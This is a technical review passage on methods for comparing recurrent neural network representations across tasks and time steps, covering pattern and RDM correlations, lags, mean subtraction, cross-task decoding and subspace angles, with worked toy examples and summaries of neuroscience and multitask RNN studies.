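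A network can retain a memory while the activity pattern that encodes it changes. In *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021), networks had to remember the orientations of two lines shown in sequence. The units changed their preferred orientations over time, and the memory of the first line moved to a different subspace while the network encoded the second. Pattern correlations between early and late steps would therefore fall, even though the network still remembers the first line. Correlating the RDMs from each pair of time steps would show whether the distances between conditions were preserved.

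Researchers can also fill the matrix by training a classifier on the hidden states at one step and testing it at all the others. Piwek and colleagues found that accuracy at other steps averaged 0.62 in networks trained with variable delays and 0.59 in those trained with fixed delays (chance was 0.5). These scores were only about 60% of the classifiers' accuracy at the steps they were trained on, so the code had changed considerably, although Piwek and colleagues describe it as stable in both groups.

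Counting steps from the arrival of an input instead of the start of the trial can help. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* (2024) studied networks that compared each new object with one seen several steps earlier. Decoders trained on newly arrived objects at one step worked almost equally well on objects that arrived at another, so the networks encoded new objects consistently throughout the sequence.

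For continuous stimuli such as films, the time points can serve as the rows of an RDM. *Long-Range Feedback Spiking Network Captures Dynamic and Static Representations* (2023) correlated the response at each time point of a film with those at all later time points. It did this for each layer of a network and each region of mouse visual cortex, then compared the resulting lists of correlations.

### The same path with a delay

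Comparing matched steps can make a difference in timing look like a difference in representation. The directions u and v from the eight-unit example are orthogonal, have the same length, and each have a mean of zero across units. Suppose the hidden state circles through them with a period of 12 steps, moving 30 degrees per step:

h_t = cos(30°t) u + sin(30°t) v

In task B the state follows the same circle L steps late. The pattern correlation at matched steps is then cos(30°L):

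| Lag in task B | Matched steps | After shifting task B by the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 1 |
| 1 step | 0.87 | 1 |
| 2 steps | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 0 | 1 |
| 6 steps | −1 | 1 |

A lag of three steps removes the entire correlation, although the state passes through the same 12 points in the same order in both tasks. In the time-by-time matrix, the lag appears as a line of 1s parallel to the diagonal, three steps away from it.

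The RDM correlation does not fall in this example. If three inputs start the state at 0, 60 and 180 degrees on the circle, the squared distances between the resulting states are 2, 8 and 6 at every step in both tasks, because the states rotate together. Averaging the 12 RDMs from a full cycle leaves these distances unchanged, but averaging the hidden states over the cycle gives zero for every input, so all the distances are zero.

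A lag between tasks can lower the RDM correlation if the distances themselves change over time. Suppose that in task A the network stores feature a of an input at step 1 and adds feature b at step 3, and that in task B it does each two steps later. At steps 3 and 4, the RDM for task A is 8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8, as in the original example. The RDM for task B is 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, because it reflects only feature a. Their correlation is 0.5, and it rises to 1 at step 5, when the network adds feature b in task B.

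A trained network's hidden state can cycle even when nothing in the task repeats. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to wait for a set time and then respond. Some networks relied on regions where the state moves very slowly, while others developed a limit cycle, a closed loop that nearby states approach and then follow. Adding a 30-millisecond period after the response made limit cycles much more common. Seemingly small differences between tasks might therefore lead separately trained networks to quite different dynamics.

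Researchers shouldn't automatically correct for a lag between trials, because it may carry information. In *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023), networks received a series of integers and had to judge whether the sum left a particular remainder after division by 3. In some networks, each integer moved the state along a limit cycle by a nearly constant amount, so its position on the cycle encoded the remainder of the running total. Shifting two trials of such a network in time to align them could erase the difference between two remainders.

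One check is to choose the best lag using half the inputs and apply it to the rest. The held-out inputs are necessary because choosing the best of many lags tends to raise the correlation by chance. If a single lag restores the correlation for the held-out inputs, a difference in timing is the likelier explanation. If different inputs need different lags, the lag may encode something about them. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares the rules by which states evolve, would treat the two circling tasks as the same, since both rotate the state by 30 degrees per step.

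### Averages and whole trajectories

A whole-trajectory RDM joins each input's hidden states from all T steps into one list of T × N numbers, where N is the number of units, and measures the distances between these lists. With squared Euclidean distance, this is just the sum of the RDMs from the separate steps:

D_ij = Σ_t ‖h_t(i) − h_t(j)‖²

With squared Euclidean distances, the whole-trajectory RDM is the sum of the RDMs at each time step, so its correlation with the corresponding RDM for another task is the same as if both had been averaged over time. Unsquared distances and correlation distance don't add up this way. For all of these distances, reordering the steps in the same way for every input leaves the whole-trajectory RDM unchanged. The RDM therefore depends on which states occur together at the same step, but not on how one state leads to the next.

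Averaging the activity itself over time discards more information. Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, measured this loss in recordings from macaque inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The monkeys viewed 1,000 images from 100 categories. A linear classifier identified the category 24.6% of the time from activity averaged between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared. A small recurrent network that received 20 successive time points, from 50 to 240 milliseconds, identified it 42.5% of the time.

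The recurrent network's extra parameters did not explain its advantage, because the same architecture reached only 25.4% accuracy when trained on the averaged activity. Shuffling the time points during training reduced its accuracy to 30%, so most of the gain depended on temporal order. The stimulus geometry also changed during the period that researchers usually average, so an average would mix early and late geometries. Anthes and colleagues used activity in V4, an earlier visual area, to predict activity in inferotemporal cortex. The RDMs of these predictions best matched the early layers of an image-recognition network at first and its late layers later on.

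Interpreting such mixtures requires assumptions about dynamics. *Challenges for using Representational Similarity Analysis to Infer Cognitive Processes* (Chen, Martin and Fischer-Baum, 2021) demonstrated this with three toy models of word reading. In the discrete model, one level of processing finishes before the next begins. In the cascading model, each level passes on partial results as it works. The interactive model also has feedback from later levels to earlier ones. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is too slow to separate these events, and at its time resolution only the discrete model gave a straightforward match between similarity and level of representation.

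Averaging a recurrent network's hidden states over a trial makes it unclear whether they represent a feature or reflect information about it received through feedback. The same ambiguity arises in fMRI studies of interactive systems. A brain region that responds similarly to words with similar sounds could represent sound, or it could represent spelling and receive information about sound through feedback. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity in an artificial network because they can record every time step separately.

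### How the hidden state changes during a sequence

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) compared the hidden state at each step with the state at the final step, using cosine distance, Euclidean distance and canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of units in each set of hidden states such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with those before it. The result doesn't change if either set undergoes an invertible linear transformation, such as rotation or stretching.

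The first test used a network that received no inputs and only rotated its hidden state at each step. Cosine and Euclidean distance between matching states mostly failed to capture the similarity between steps because they compare the states' positions directly, as pattern correlation does. CCA treated all the steps as equivalent, and correlating RDMs built from Euclidean distances would also give a similarity of 1.

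Morcos and colleagues then studied LSTMs trained to predict the next word of a text. Over sequences of 20 steps, even CCA showed little similarity to the final state until late in the sequence. But each step brought a new word, so the hidden states needed to hold different information at different steps. To separate the effect of new inputs from that of the recurrent dynamics, the researchers repeated the same input for 20 steps. The states were highly similar under CCA if the repetition began after only a few different words, but CCA distance rose markedly if it began after many. How the state changed therefore depended on the network's history as well as on the current input.

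CCA ignores stretching, so it can miss a change that matters when tasks switch. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*, Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025) trained a network on two noisy inputs, with a context cue that stayed on throughout the trial. The network had to report the sign of the first input in one context and the sign of the second input in the other.

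Their analysis measures how far the hidden state moves when an input changes slightly. Let A hold these sensitivities, with one row per unit and one column per input. They begin at zero and follow the equation

dA/dt = (Wφ′(x) − I)A + B du/dκ

Here x is the hidden state, W holds the recurrent weights, B holds the input weights, and I is the identity matrix. φ′(x) is the slope of each unit's activation function, and du/dκ is how the input signal changes with the quantities that the researchers vary. The cue acts indirectly, by changing x and thus the slopes, so the same weights can amplify an input in one context and suppress it in the other. The matrix AᵀA gives the squared distances between the hidden states for nearby inputs, much as an RDM does for a finite set.

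Early in the trial, the network was about equally sensitive to both inputs. By the time of the response, it had become much less sensitive to the irrelevant input, and its representational space had stretched along the relevant input near the boundary between positive and negative values.

The four-input example shows what such a change would do to the correlations. Suppose both tasks store feature a along u and feature b along v, but each gradually compresses the feature that it does not need. With squared Euclidean distances and no constant shift from the cue, the results are:

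| Length of the irrelevant feature, relative to the relevant one | Pattern correlation | RDM correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 71% | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 0.80 | −0.04 |
| 0% | 0 | −0.5 |

At 50%, a noise-free linear readout could still recover both features perfectly in both tasks, even though the RDM correlation is close to zero. CCA would stay at 1 until the irrelevant feature disappeared completely, then drop to 0.

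Similar changes can occur within a single task. Pellegrino and Chadwick also trained a network to remember two angles and report them in order. The hidden states for all combinations of angles formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). Its shape stayed stable during the delay, but when recall began, the network compressed whichever angle it was not reporting. If recall starts earlier in one condition than in another, comparing matched time steps could show a drop in RDM correlation even though the network processes the angles in the same way.

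### Layers and modules

A network with several recurrent layers has a hidden state, and thus an RDM, for each layer. Researchers can compute both correlations when they compare one layer across tasks, but normally only the RDM correlation when they compare different layers or separately trained networks.

In an early example, *Modeling the dynamics of human brain activity with recurrent neural networks* (Güçlü and van Gerven, 2016) trained two-layer recurrent networks to predict people's fMRI responses to films. The paper calculated RDMs for the film features the networks received, each layer's internal states, and the predicted brain responses.

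| RDM correlation with | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Predicted responses | 0.61 | 0.93 |

The geometry thus became less like the input's and more like the output's from one layer to the next. The 0.93 is less surprising given that the predicted responses were weighted sums of the second layer's hidden state. The rows of these RDMs were successive moments in the films, so the low correlations with the features could partly reflect the network's memory of earlier moments, which is the explanation Güçlü and van Gerven favour.

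In some networks, layers also differ in timing. Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018), in *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*, built networks in which a signal takes one step, representing 10 milliseconds, to pass from each layer to the next. If a cue first changes layer 1 at step 10, it can't change layer 4 before step 13 unless there is a shortcut between layers. The correlation in layer 4 would therefore stay high for three steps after it began to fall in layer 1. Many other recurrent networks update all their layers within one step, so they don't have this lag.

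Researchers can also compute an RDM for each module, a group of units with its own role or connections, as Shao and colleagues did with their networks. Squared Euclidean distances add across modules, so the module with the largest distances dominates the RDM of the whole network. Suppose a large sensory module stores features a and b in both tasks, with activations three times as strong as in the original example. Its squared distances are then nine times as large (72, 72, 144, 144, 72, 72). A second module, with activations of the original strength, stores only a in task A and only b in task B. Across tasks, the second module's RDMs correlate at −0.5, but the whole network's RDMs correlate at 0.98. Researchers could detect the second module's change by computing separate RDMs or by rescaling each module's distances before combining them.

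### Positions in convolutional networks

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image, and each filter, or channel, produces a map of its responses. In a convolutional recurrent network, the hidden state is a stack of these maps, so researchers have to decide how to treat position.

Researchers can flatten the maps into one list, which contains 50,176 numbers for 256 maps of 14 by 14 positions. They can also pool each map by averaging over its positions, which leaves 256 numbers. Morcos and colleagues did this when they compared image-recognition networks.

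Suppose a network has one channel for vertical edges and one for horizontal edges, each with four positions. The same image produces a response to a vertical edge at position 2 in task A and at position 3 in task B:

| | Vertical-edge channel | Horizontal-edge channel | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0 |
| Task B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0 |

The cosine similarity of the flattened maps is 0 because no unit is active in both tasks. (Pearson's correlation is −0.14.) The similarity of the pooled responses is 1. Low flattened similarity with high pooled similarity therefore suggests that the same features have moved, while low values for both suggest that the network is responding to different features.

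Another option is to compute a separate RDM at each position from the channel responses there. Correlating these RDMs across tasks gives a map of where in the image the stimulus geometry differs. Like flattening, this method treats a moved feature as a change. Recurrent connections can spread activity to neighbouring positions over several steps, so a lag between tasks may look like a shift in space. Pooling is less sensitive to such shifts, but it can give a distance of zero between an object on the left and the same object on the right, so it is unsuitable when either task depends on location.

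## Which internal changes lower the correlation?

Several changes inside a network can lower a cross-task correlation, and some of them leave the arrangement of the inputs intact. We can compare these changes in the eight-unit network by altering one thing at a time and working out both correlations by hand. In task A, the hidden state still follows h = a u + b v, where a and b are the input's two features, each +1 or −1. Each change below gives task B a different rule. We hold timing and position fixed, because a time lag or a shifted feature can also lower the correlations.

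### Five changes to task B

Every noise-free state in this network has a mean of zero across units, so the pattern correlation between two states is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Each of the vectors u, v, w and z has a dot product of 2 with itself and 0 with each of the others. Every state in task A therefore has a squared length of 2 + 2 = 4.

Suppose the cue for task B adds the same signal to every state, so that h = a u + b v + 2w. The squared length rises to 2 + 2 + 8 = 12. The dot product with the task A state stays at 4 because task A has no activity along w. The pattern correlation is therefore 4/√(4 × 12) = 0.58. But 2w cancels when we subtract one task B state from another, so all the distances are the same as in task A and the RDM correlation is 1.

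The network might instead store both features in new directions, as h = a w + b z. The two tasks then use different units, so the dot product and the pattern correlation are both 0. The four states still form a square of the same size, which keeps the RDM correlation at 1.

Halving all activity gives h = ½(a u + b v). The dot product is 2 and the lengths are 2 and 1, so the pattern correlation is 2/(2 × 1) = 1. The squared distances shrink to 2, 2, 4, 4, 2, 2, but the RDM correlation is also 1 because it does not depend on scale.

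If task B drops feature b, then h = a u. The dot product of this state with the original is 2 and its squared length is 2, so the pattern correlation is 2/√(4 × 2) = 0.71. Inputs that differ only in b now produce identical states. The squared distances become 0, 8, 8, 8, 8, 0, and their correlation with the original distances (8, 8, 16, 16, 8, 8) is 0.5.

The final change leaves the rule alone and adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5 to every unit in both measurements. Over eight units, the noise has an expected squared length of 4, the same as the signal. The dot product is still 4 on average, but each squared length is now about 8, so the pattern correlation is about 4/8 = 0.5. The RDM correlation is unstable because a squared distance whose true value is 8 has a standard deviation of about 7, nearly as large as the gap between near pairs (8) and far pairs (16). With only six distances,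 the RDM correlation can be high for one pair of recordings and negative for another.

| Change in task B | Hidden state | Pattern correlation | Euclidean RDM correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant task signal | a u + b v + 2w | 0.58 | 1 |
| New directions | a w + b z | 0 | 1 |
| Half the activity | ½(a u + b v) | 1 | 1 |
| Feature b dropped | a u | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Noise in both measurements | a u + b v + noise | about 0.5 | unstable |

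The constant signal lowers the pattern correlation more than the loss of a feature does, although it leaves the stimulus geometry unchanged. The size of a drop is therefore not a measure of how much a change matters. The drop from a constant signal depends heavily on the signal's strength. For a signal of k w, the pattern correlation is √(2/(2 + k²)), which is 0.82 when k is 1 and 0.14 when k is 10. RDM correlation avoids this problem, but it is 1 for three quite different changes and for no change at all. The noisy network's pattern correlation would also be about 0.5 between two measurements of the same task, so its drop from that baseline is zero.

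### What each change could mean for a readout

Suppose one fixed set of readout weights, q, must report feature b in task A and feature a in task B. With a constant task signal, the output in task B is

q·h = (q·u) a + (q·v) b + 2(q·w)

The weights on a and b are the same as in task A; only the offset differs. A constant signal can therefore indicate the task to a linear readout, but it can't switch the readout from one feature to the other. If q·w is 0, the signal has no immediate effect on the output. Ostojic and Fusi (2023), in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, call such directions "output-null". The signal may still affect later states through the recurrent connections.

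Moving the features to new directions solves the problem, because the readout q = v + w then gives 2b in task A and 2a in task B, with no interference from the other feature. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* gives this explanation for networks that held two line orientations in nearly orthogonal subspaces. But orthogonal directions are not always learned. Piwek and colleagues found them even in untrained networks, where they arose because the two colours arrived through separate inputs.

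Separation can also develop with training. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025) recorded from mice running along two virtual tracks that looked identical except for one stretch, which indicated where the reward would be. Over days of learning, the pattern correlation between matching places on the two tracks fell until the patterns were nearly orthogonal in most regions, though it stayed high at the beginning and end. The researchers traced the fall to individual neurons that came to respond in particular states of the task. This makes separation a better explanation than a constant signal for each track, which could also lower the correlation.

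Halving the activity halves the readout's output. In a noise-free network, this would not affect a readout that needs only the sign of a feature, but one that reports an exact tilt would be wrong unless something compensated. With noise, even the sign becomes less reliable. If the noise in every unit has a variance of 0.5, the activity along u is +2 or −2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and its sign is correct 98% of the time. Halving the signal but not the noise lowers this to 84%. Such a change could reflect gain control, which scales responses without altering what they encode. A cue can produce it by moving units to a shallower part of their activation curve. If the slopes change by different amounts in different units, the directions will change as well.

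Dropping feature b could be a way of selecting relevant information. The readout q = u + v then gives the correct answer, 2a, in task B. In task A, it gives 2a + 2b, so the network would also have to suppress a there.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems et al., 2022) describes a small recurrent network that works this way. Two of its four groups of neurons respond to opposite directions of motion and two to opposite colours. The readout weights are 1, −1, 1 and −1 in both tasks, as in u + v. The colour-task cue inhibits the motion neurons, and the motion-task cue inhibits the colour neurons. Neurons can't have negative activity, so enough inhibition silences them. While the stimulus is on, the irrelevant feature builds up more slowly than the relevant one. Continued inhibition during the delay then suppresses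 the irrelevant feature, until only the relevant one remains at the time of the response.

In that network, a constant input from the cue causes the selection. The two changes can therefore be different stages of one process. Which one a researcher finds may depend on the time step and on whether they record before or after the nonlinearity.

### Telling the changes apart

Four further measurements can distinguish these cases, and the table applies them to the example. "Distance along a" means the squared distance between two task B inputs that differ only in feature a.

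| Change in task B | Pattern correlation after subtracting each task's mean | Accuracy of task A decoders for a and b | Angles between subspaces | Distance along a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant task signal | 1 | 100%, 100% | 0°, 0° | 8, 8 |
| New directions | 0 | 50%, 50% | 90°, 90° | 8, 8 |
| Half the activity | 1 | 100%, 100% | 0°, 0° | 2, 2 |
| Feature b dropped | 0.71 | 100%, 50% | 0° (one direction) | 8, 0 |
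| Noise in both measurements | about 0.57 | 98%, 98% | unstable | 16, 16 on average |

No single column of the table distinguishes all five changes. For example, decoders trained in task A work perfectly both when a constant signal is added and when activity is halved, but the distances differ between these two cases.

### Subtracting the mean pattern

A task's mean pattern is the average of its hidden states over all inputs, taken separately for each unit. With the constant signal, this mean is 2w in task B and zero in task A. Subtracting each task's mean raises the pattern correlation from 0.58 to 1. The means are already zero when the features move to new directions or when b disappears, so subtracting them leaves those correlations unchanged. A correlation that recovers after the subtraction suggests that the cue added a constant signal.

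Each task's own mean must be subtracted from its states. The mean over both tasks together is w, and subtracting that instead leaves −w in every task A state and +w in every task B state. The pattern correlation then falls to 0.33, which is lower than before any subtraction.

Subtracting the mean pattern changes what the correlation means, even when researchers do it correctly. In *The consequences of subtracting the mean pattern in fMRI multivariate correlation analyses*, Garrido, Vaziri-Pashkam and colleagues (2013) simulated the responses of 100 voxels to faces and houses in two halves of a brain scan. The face patterns correlated at 0.7 between the halves. All other correlations, including houses with houses, were about 0.3 because all the patterns shared some activity. After the subtraction, the correlation between halves was positive and equal for faces and houses, so the houses looked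 just as reliable as the faces. This happened because, with only two conditions, subtracting their mean always leaves two patterns that are exact opposites.

The mean depends on the researcher's choice of inputs as well as on the common activity. Suppose we present only ++ and +−. The mean in task A is then u, and subtracting it removes feature a. If task B has dropped b, both of its states equal u, so subtracting the mean leaves nothing and the pattern correlation is undefined. Garrido and colleagues recommend working with the original data in most cases. For comparisons across tasks, it seems better to use inputs that balance the features and report the correlation both before and after the subtraction.

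The subtraction also discards the task signal, which may be important. Kaufman, Seely and colleagues (2016), in *The Largest Response Component in the Motor Cortex Reflects Movement Timing*, recorded from two monkeys that reached for targets along straight and curved paths. The largest component of the neural response was nearly identical for every reach. It changed sharply about 150 milliseconds before the movement began, and the timing of that change predicted most of the trial-by-trial variation in reaction time. Subtracting the mean over reaches would remove almost all of this component. The remaining activity would still show which movement the monkey would make, but would contain much less information about when.

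Researchers can keep track of the loss by reporting its size. *Different population dynamics in the supplementary motor area and motor cortex* divides the variance of the mean across conditions by the total variance over all times and conditions. For our network, a similar ratio using squared lengths is 8/12, so the subtraction removes two thirds of the activity in task B.

### Testing a decoder on the other task

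In cross-task decoding, researchers train a decoder on states from task A and test it on states from task B without retraining. In the example, the decoder for feature a takes the sign of u·h. If the features have moved to new directions, u·h is zero for every input and the decoder performs at chance, but a decoder trained in task B would succeed. If b has disappeared, even a decoder for b trained in task B would fail. Researchers therefore need to train decoders within each task before interpreting a failure to transfer.

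Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues (2024), in *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks*, use the term cross-condition generalisation performance for a decoder's accuracy on conditions it was not trained on. This accuracy is high when the direction that encodes the feature is about the same in the training and test conditions. They recorded from two monkeys that followed a "stay" or "shift" rule indicated by a visual cue and performed equally well. Decoders could identify the rule in one monkey while the cue was on screen but did not transfer to new conditions, as they did in the other monkey. A network may thus encode the same information in two tasks so differently that one decoder cannot read it in both. *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* applied cross-task decoding to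 recurrent networks and found that transfer depended on their architecture.

A constant signal can make a decoder fail even if the feature's direction has not changed. If the cue adds 2u instead of 2w, the decoder's output is 2a + 4, which is always positive, so its accuracy drops to 50%. Subtracting each task's mean before decoding restores accuracy to 100%.

Accuracy below chance can also indicate that a feature's direction has reversed. If task B reverses both features, so that h = −a u − b v, the decoders are wrong every time, although the RDM correlation is 1. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports a partial reversal of this kind. A decoder learned to distinguish left from right using activity related to a person's own position on a screen. With chance at 50%, it was 73% accurate for the position of the prey that the person was chasing and 32% accurate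 for the position of the other prey.

A decoder can transfer between tasks with high accuracy even if the code differs. Suppose the direction for feature a turns by 60 degrees, from u towards w. The decoder's output shrinks from ±2 to ±1 but keeps the correct sign, so accuracy is still 100% in a noise-free network. With the noise used above, it is 84%, compared with 98% within task A. *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests* (Soto and Narasiwodeyar, 2023) argues that above-chance transfer is evidence only against a completely different code. It recommends also testing whether accuracy falls when the context changes. Transfer without a significant fall suggests that the code tolerates the change. If accuracy falls but stays above chance, as in this example, the two tests do not determine whether the code is closer to being the same or different.

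Turning the signal by 60 degrees and halving it while the noise stays constant both reduce the task A decoder's accuracy to 84%. Training a new decoder in task B distinguishes the two changes, because accuracy would return to 98% after the turn but stay at 84% after the halving.

### Angles between subspaces

The states of each task vary within a subspace, such as the plane that contains u and v. Researchers usually estimate it with principal component analysis (PCA), which subtracts the mean of the states and finds the directions along which they vary most. They then compute the principal angles between the two tasks' subspaces. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies a language model, gives the procedure. The columns of a matrix A are unit-length, mutually orthogonal directions that span one subspace, and the columns of B are the same for the other. The singular values of AᵀB are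 the cosines of the angles, starting with the smallest angle. In our network, new directions make every entry of AᵀB zero, so both angles are 90 degrees.

These angles need a baseline because random directions in a large network are nearly orthogonal. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√N, where N is the number of units, which gives an angle of 69 degrees for eight units and 86 degrees for 256. In a large network, an angle of 86 degrees is therefore weak evidence that training separated the tasks, while 40 degrees would be good evidence that they share something. *Arithmetic in the Wild* compares its results with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors* uses a stricter baseline of artificial data that preserve how the activity covaries over time and across targets, but not across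 neurons.

Small angles don't guarantee a shared code. If task B swaps the features, so that h = b u + a v, both tasks use the same plane and both angles are zero, but the task A decoder for a now outputs b and is right only half the time. Small angles don't necessarily imply much interference either. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* found only slight interference between information in two prefrontal cortex subspaces that were significantly closer than expected by chance.

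Angles can also fail to show the loss of a feature, because the line along u lies entirely within the task A plane. We can detect the loss by measuring how much of each task's variance the other task's components explain. The task A components explain all the variance in task B, but the single task B component explains only half the variance in task A. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* uses this kind of comparison for the activity before and during a movement.

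### Distances along each feature

The simplest way to distinguish lower gain from a lost feature is to look at the distances themselves. Halving the activity reduces the squared distance along both features from 8 to 2, whereas dropping b leaves it at 8 along a and reduces it to 0 along b. The distances must be Euclidean because, as *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) notes, correlation distance ignores scale.

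In our example, noise adds 8 to each squared distance on average, so a lost feature b would still appear to have a squared distance of 8 unless researchers used cross-validated distances. *Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (2026) points out that cross-validation can't remove this bias from correlation distances in the same way.

Real networks may change in several ways at once. If task B both drops b and adds 2w, the pattern correlation is 0.32. Subtracting the means raises it to 0.71, and the rest of the drop occurs because conditions in task B no longer differ along b. To handle such combinations, Flesch and colleagues fitted a model to the joint RDM of both tasks. It has one parameter for the separation between tasks, one for the rotation of one task's features relative to the other's, and four for how much each task compresses each feature. They averaged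 the estimates from 1,000 fits with random starting values, because each result depended on those values.

That model has only three dimensions, one for the task and two for the features, so it cannot represent a move of both features to entirely new directions. The cross-task part of the joint RDM can still identify this case. With new directions, the squared distance between a task A state and a task B state is 8 for every pair of inputs. With the constant signal, it is 8 when the inputs are the same, 16 when one feature differs, and 24 when both differ.

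## What has been found in networks trained on several tasks?

Most studies of multitask recurrent networks have measured decoding accuracy, distances or subspaces instead of correlating one task's RDM with another's. These measures respond to different internal changes, so two studies' findings about whether tasks share a representation can appear to conflict only because the studies used different measures. The results also depend on the networks' architecture, training and required outputs.

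### Remembering or categorising the same orientation

Shao and colleagues compared remembering a line's exact orientation with categorising it, in both people and networks. Each trial presented two tilted lines in turn, then one cue indicating which line mattered and another indicating the task. The two categorisation rules had boundaries 45 degrees apart.

Each network had 600 recurrent units in three modules of 200, connected in a chain. The first module received the stimuli and cues, and the last one drove the output. The modules stood for early visual cortex, a parietal region and a frontal region of the human brain. The researchers trained 20 networks of each of two types. One type had only two output units, which signalled a choice. The other type had 15 more, which it had to use to report the orientation itself in both tasks.

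The researchers then trained decoders to read the orientation from each module during the delay. The task had opposite effects in the two types of network:

| Network's output | First module | Middle module | Last module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice only | No significant difference (p = 0.09) | Better when remembering (p = 0.011) | Better when remembering (p = 0.007) |
| Choice and orientation | No significant difference (p = 0.44) | No significant difference (p = 0.21) | Better when categorising (p = 0.026) |

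The orientation signal in the human frontal region was stronger during categorisation than during the memory task, as it was in the last module of the networks that reported the orientation. In visual cortex, the signal was stronger during the memory task. Neither type of network significantly reproduced this pattern in its first module.

A network that only has to choose can discard the exact tilt once it has computed the category, which would explain why decoding was worse during categorisation. Networks that also had to output the orientation couldn't discard it, but this doesn't explain why decoding became better during categorisation, because they had to report the orientation in both tasks. Some of the reversal could come from another difference between the two types of network. The choice-only networks received two response options before answering and had to pick the one that matched,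 while the others reported the category directly.

Shao and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each task. Because each decoder adapts to its own task, its accuracy would not fall if the network only added a constant task signal or encoded orientation along new directions. The lower accuracy therefore suggests that the orientation signal became weaker relative to other activity, or that the network partly dropped it. Separate decoders can't show whether the network encodes orientation along the same directions in both tasks.

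The study used RSA to compare the networks with people. For each module, the researchers averaged the RDMs of all 20 networks and computed Kendall's τ between the average and each participant's RDM for the corresponding brain region. Networks that reported the orientation matched people better, particularly in the last module. These scores measure how closely a network resembles a brain, so a high τ is not evidence that the network's stimulus geometry stayed the same when the task changed. Averaging the RDMs also hides any differences among seeds.

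The number of rules also affected the networks. To separate category information from orientation, each network was scored by a decoder's accuracy for the true categories minus its accuracy for categories defined by the other rule. Networks trained with one fixed rule scored higher in all three modules than networks that switched between two. In people, this score was above zero only in an experiment with a single rule. The geometry of a category task can therefore vary with the number of rules, even when the stimuli and the kind of response are the same.

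### Networks fitted to people's choices

Habibi, Verbeke and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Anchors Facilitate Task Encoding in Continual Learning*, used recurrent networks to look for differences in how people had learned. Participants sorted the same eight drawings of insects in three tasks. The insects differed in their legs, antennae and jaws, and a different feature mattered in each task. Some participants chose between meaningful labels, such as "warm" and "cold" for an insect's preferred habitat. Others answered yes or no when asked whether the insect could live on a planet of a given colour.

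The researchers trained networks of 48 recurrent units to predict the participants' responses, including their mistakes. The task cue was always one of three inputs set to 1, so the networks never received the labels. Any effect of the labels on the hidden states had to come through the participants' choices. Prediction accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, which makes it less likely that a difference in hidden states came from a poorer fit in one group.

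The study computed two scores from the hidden states. Task separation is the Euclidean distance between the states that the same insect evokes in two tasks, averaged over insects and pairs of tasks. Task specialisation is the Spearman correlation between a task's 8-by-8 RDM and an ideal RDM for that task. The table shows both scores for the four-input example above, under the assumption that task B requires only feature a and that its ideal RDM has a 1 for pairs of inputs that differ in a and a 0 for all other pairs.

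| Change in task B | Task separation | Task specialisation in task B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Constant task signal | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| New directions | 2.83 | 0.5 |
| Half the activity | 1 | 0.5 |
| Feature b dropped | 1.41 | 1 |

Separation is above zero for all four changes, so a high score does not identify which one occurred. For example, it can't distinguish a constant signal from a move to new directions, because both put the two states for each input 2.83 apart. Separation also grows if a network's activity is larger overall. Specialisation can detect the loss of the irrelevant feature.

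In the first experiment, which had 265 participants, separation was higher for the group with meaningful labels (p = 0.028), but the labels explained only about 2% of the variance and had no significant effect on specialisation. Two later experiments did not replicate the effect on separation (p = 0.99 and p = 0.74). One of them compared meaningful labels with arbitrary shapes instead of with "yes" and "no". The evidence that meaningful labels separate the tasks in these networks is therefore weak, and Habibi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

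The order of events had a larger effect. Networks that received the task cue before the insect had higher separation and specialisation than those that received it afterwards, with order explaining about 8% of the variance in separation. The higher separation may arise simply because an early cue has five more time steps to push the hidden state away from its position in the other tasks. The higher specialisation suggests that the early cue also changed which insects the network represented as similar.

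Both scores predicted participants' accuracy during training in all three experiments that included networks. This is partly what we'd expect from fitting networks to participants' responses. Someone who ignores the cue gives the same answer for an insect in every task, and a network can reproduce those answers without separating the tasks.

### Plain and gated networks

*Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models* provides more direct evidence about whether tasks use the same directions. Its networks received sequences of six images of objects and had to report whether each object matched the one shown one, two or three images earlier. Combining these three intervals with three kinds of match (location, category or individual identity) gave nine tasks. An image-recognition network processed each image, and the recurrent network received its output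 along with a cue for the task.

The researchers compared plain recurrent networks with two gated types, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have a simpler set of gates. The plain networks had 512 units and the gated ones 256, so that their performance and parameter counts would be similar. All the networks exceeded 95% accuracy in training and 90% on familiar objects seen from new angles.

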